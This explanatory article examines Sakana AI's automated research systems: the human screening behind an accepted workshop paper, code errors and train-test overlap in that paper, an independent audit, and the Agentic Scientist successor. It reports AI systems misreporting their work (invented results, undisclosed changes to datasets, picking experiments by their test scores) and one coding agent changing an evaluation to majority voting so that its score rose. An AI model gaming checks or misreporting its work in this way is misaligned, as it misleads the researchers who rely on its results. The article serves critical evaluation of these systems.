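According to Yamada and colleagues' preprint, the system first generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the developers changed the prompt to favour applied fields such as agriculture and public health. The Nature paper gives the two counts as 25 and 136 and does not explain the difference. The developers picked three of these ideas, ran each several times with different seeds and submitted the best manuscript for each.

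The researchers first checked that an idea suited the workshop and was feasible for current models. They then discarded experiments whose code failed or did not faithfully test the hypothesis. Finally, they checked the papers for broken citations, missing figures and incorrect length.

The developers argue that this was selection, not editing. Nobody changed the code, results or text of the submitted papers, and the system would have produced the same three papers without any screening, along with many worse ones. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They said they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, not how often it could.

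That argument holds for the narrow question they asked, but people decided whether the code tested the hypothesis, which is a large part of doing research. The test also doesn't establish a success rate. One in three overstates it, because the three papers were the best of 37 write-ups, while one in 37 may understate it, because reviewers never saw the other 34. At the prices in Hoang Yell's guide, 30 full experimental runs and 37 write-ups would cost roughly $640 to $790 in model fees, not counting people's time.

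The pest paper had more human help. The system could not reliably fetch real-world data, so the developers downloaded a dataset from Kaggle by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size to save time. They then picked an idea that fitted the dataset. The finished paper still gave the full size, 25,126 images, although the experiments used about 2,500.

The pest paper's reviewers found problems visible in the text. The paper drew conclusions about "real-world agricultural settings" from photos that the code had blurred, shifted or recoloured. It also introduced an Environmental Robustness Score, the accuracy on altered photos divided by the accuracy on normal ones, without explaining why this was a good measure. The code calculates the score as described, but a model that classified only 40% of photos correctly in both sets would get a perfect score.

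### What the accepted paper tested

The accepted paper asks whether a training penalty can help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. Its network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal summary called the hidden state. The task is to work out short sums such as "3+4". The paper defines the training objective as:

L_total = L_main + λ × L_comp

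L_comp = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ ‖h_(t+1) − h_t‖²

Here L_main is the error in the predicted answer, h_t is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the hidden state changes sharply from one symbol to the next. Smoother changes were meant to push the network to build up an answer from its parts.

Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was about 84%, counting a test answer as right if it was within 0.5 of the true value. Raising λ reduced L_comp, as intended, but did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

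Yamada and colleagues inspected the code and found that it applied the penalty to the embeddings instead of the hidden states. An embedding is the list of numbers that the LSTM receives for a symbol. For "3+4", the code pushes the embeddings of "3", "+" and "4" closer together. This makes digits and operators harder to tell apart, and it does not directly constrain how the LSTM combines them. The experiment therefore did not test the method described in the paper. One reviewer, working from the text alone, praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden representations.

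### The overlap between training and test data

The paper describes its 200 test expressions as "not seen during training". The developers ran the data generator ten times, using addition and multiplication with 1,000 training expressions, and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. They said this could make the results less reliable.

The published generator suggests that the overlap was much worse. What follows is a calculation from that code, not a finding by the developers. The function picks two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator, so with two operators there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that a particular expression never comes up in 1,000 random draws is:

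(161/162)^1000 ≈ 0.002

On average, then, about 99.8% of test items would already have appeared in training.

The 57% probably comes from counting each shared expression once. A test set of 200 random draws has about 115 different expressions, nearly all of which are also in the training set, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%. The developers describe the digits as 0 to 9, but the same count would then give about 63%, so the 57% fits the published code better.

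With all four operators there are 324 possible expressions, and about 95% of test items would still appear in the training data. The expressions also don't get longer as operators are added, because this function always generates two digits and one operator. The paper's finding that "complex" expressions are harder is therefore about a wider choice of operations, not the longer or nested expressions that its introduction mentions.

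An accuracy of 84% on such a test mostly measures how well the network learned sums it had already seen, and very little of how well it handles new combinations, which were the subject of the paper. Because of this and the misplaced penalty, the negative result is almost no evidence for or against the original hypothesis. The developers' judgment that the paper was "technically sound" seems generous.

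The paper also describes one of its own figures incorrectly. An appendix compares the LSTM with a version that has an attention mechanism, which lets a network draw on all parts of its input at once. The figure shows 100% accuracy with attention, well above the plain LSTM, but the text and caption describe the two as similar. The developers repeated the comparison with the numbers 10 to 19. Accuracy fell to 56% with attention and from 85% to zero without it, so they concluded that the original task was too easy.

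Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap or the misplaced penalty, which were errors in the code and the paper's most serious faults. The reviewers sensibly asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and for tests on other kinds of network and on less artificial data.

### Limits the developers report

In the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues list common failures: naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, experimental errors, a lack of rigour, repeated figures and inaccurate citations. Such errors can extend to invented results, such as the temperature-scaling result in the label-noise paper.

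Like the label-noise paper, the pest paper had question marks in place of some references, because the citation labels matched no entry in the reference list. The accepted paper's references were real but sometimes poorly chosen, which checking that each reference exists would not catch. The paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it, and cited a well-known method for fast adaptation to new tasks as if it concerned compositional generalization.

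Checking everything else also takes time, as Yamada wrote in the abstract of a talk at the same workshop. Yamada added that the system struggles to produce novel, high-impact hypotheses and to justify its design decisions with expert knowledge. The developers suggest that the approach could extend beyond computer experiments to automated chemistry laboratories, but they have not tested it there.

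### An independent test

The developers audited only papers they chose themselves. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) independently tested version 2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and picking results after seeing how they turned out.

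The researchers invented a task that could not have been in the language models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require an even number of squares and a red fourth shape. Inventing the task also gave them full control over the difficulty and the data.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled their order in every run. The systems had to choose four, seeing only the names and the best previous score on each dataset. They tended to pick the first few on the list or those with high previous scores, which were the easier ones. They did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well.

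To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A model that hadn't trained on the test data should then score at most about 80% or 70% on the test set, so a higher score would suggest leakage. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the supplied data without saying so in the paper. The pest paper's image count is a similar error, although in that case people had reduced the dataset.

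Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics, but the choice of metric could depend on the order in which the task description listed them, and the systems sometimes replaced the requested metric with another. The most serious fault was in how both systems chose which experiments to report. They had access to the test results when choosing, and favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. A test score is a fair estimate of performance only if it isn't used to choose the experiment. Version 2's search compares many nodes and keeps the best, so this fault could make its results look better than they are.

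The researchers also measured how well a language model could detect these faults. Given only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it reached 74%, still misjudging about a quarter of cases. The worst faults in the accepted workshop paper also came to light only when people read the code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

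### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI released a successor in October 2026. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a system built around coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit whole code repositories and work for long periods. Several agents investigate different hypotheses in parallel and share what they learn.

Each investigation starts with a written contract, in which one agent uses the earlier results to set out a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which is a list of conditions the experiment must meet. A different agent then writes and runs the code. This separation could catch the kind of drift that affected the pest paper, because the system keeps the original intention on record and checks the code against it. But a program can become the new best one without meeting every condition in the rubric, as long as it passes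 the evaluator's correctness check and scores higher.

After the search, the system runs further comparisons and removes individual components to see what produced the gain. The writing agent must link its claims to result files, and another agent checks the numbers and conclusions in every round of revision. In principle, this should stop the system from reporting an experiment that never ran. The system can also test the final program on data not used in the search, which addresses the selection problem that Luo and colleagues found.

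The Agentic Scientist needs a starting program and another that scores each attempt. An agent can draft both from a short description, but Lange and colleagues report that this may fail on larger tasks. People prepared all five tasks in the main evaluation. This is a partial return to version 1's code templates.

That evaluation covered 70 projects, with 14 combinations of model and coding agent on each task. Papers from newer models generally scored higher, while the choice of coding agent made little difference. However, the scores came from the same Automated Reviewer as before, and there was no direct comparison with version 2. Lange and colleagues treat the scores as a proxy for perceived quality, not as proof that the science is correct.

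Tests on new problems provide better evidence. In one project, the system designed an optimisation algorithm, which the researchers tested on seven simulated control tasks that the system had not used during its search. The algorithm matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five. In another project, the system improved a training program for a mathematical language model, raising test accuracy from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mainly by combining published techniques.

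The second project also exposed a weakness in the rubrics. In two of three runs with a coding agent called Pi, the agent changed the evaluation to take a majority vote over several of the model's answers instead of using a single answer. This raised the validation score without improving the training method. The rubric didn't prohibit this change, and the researchers found it only by checking the programs by hand. Lange and colleagues advise people to inspect and validate results even when they pass the system's own checks, because the rubrics and evaluators may miss errors of method or reward shortcuts.

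Only one paper made with the new system has gone through outside peer review. It concerns a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method, and the ALIFE 2026 conference on artificial life accepted it as a talk. Reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. People chose the topic, moved the work to new test environments and checked the results. Before submission they added text equal to 17.5% of the generated manuscript's length and deleted 10.7%. They toned down a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a rival that performed about equally well, and removed citations that did not support the text. The acceptance is evidence that the system can help researchers, but it does not repeat the ICBINB test.
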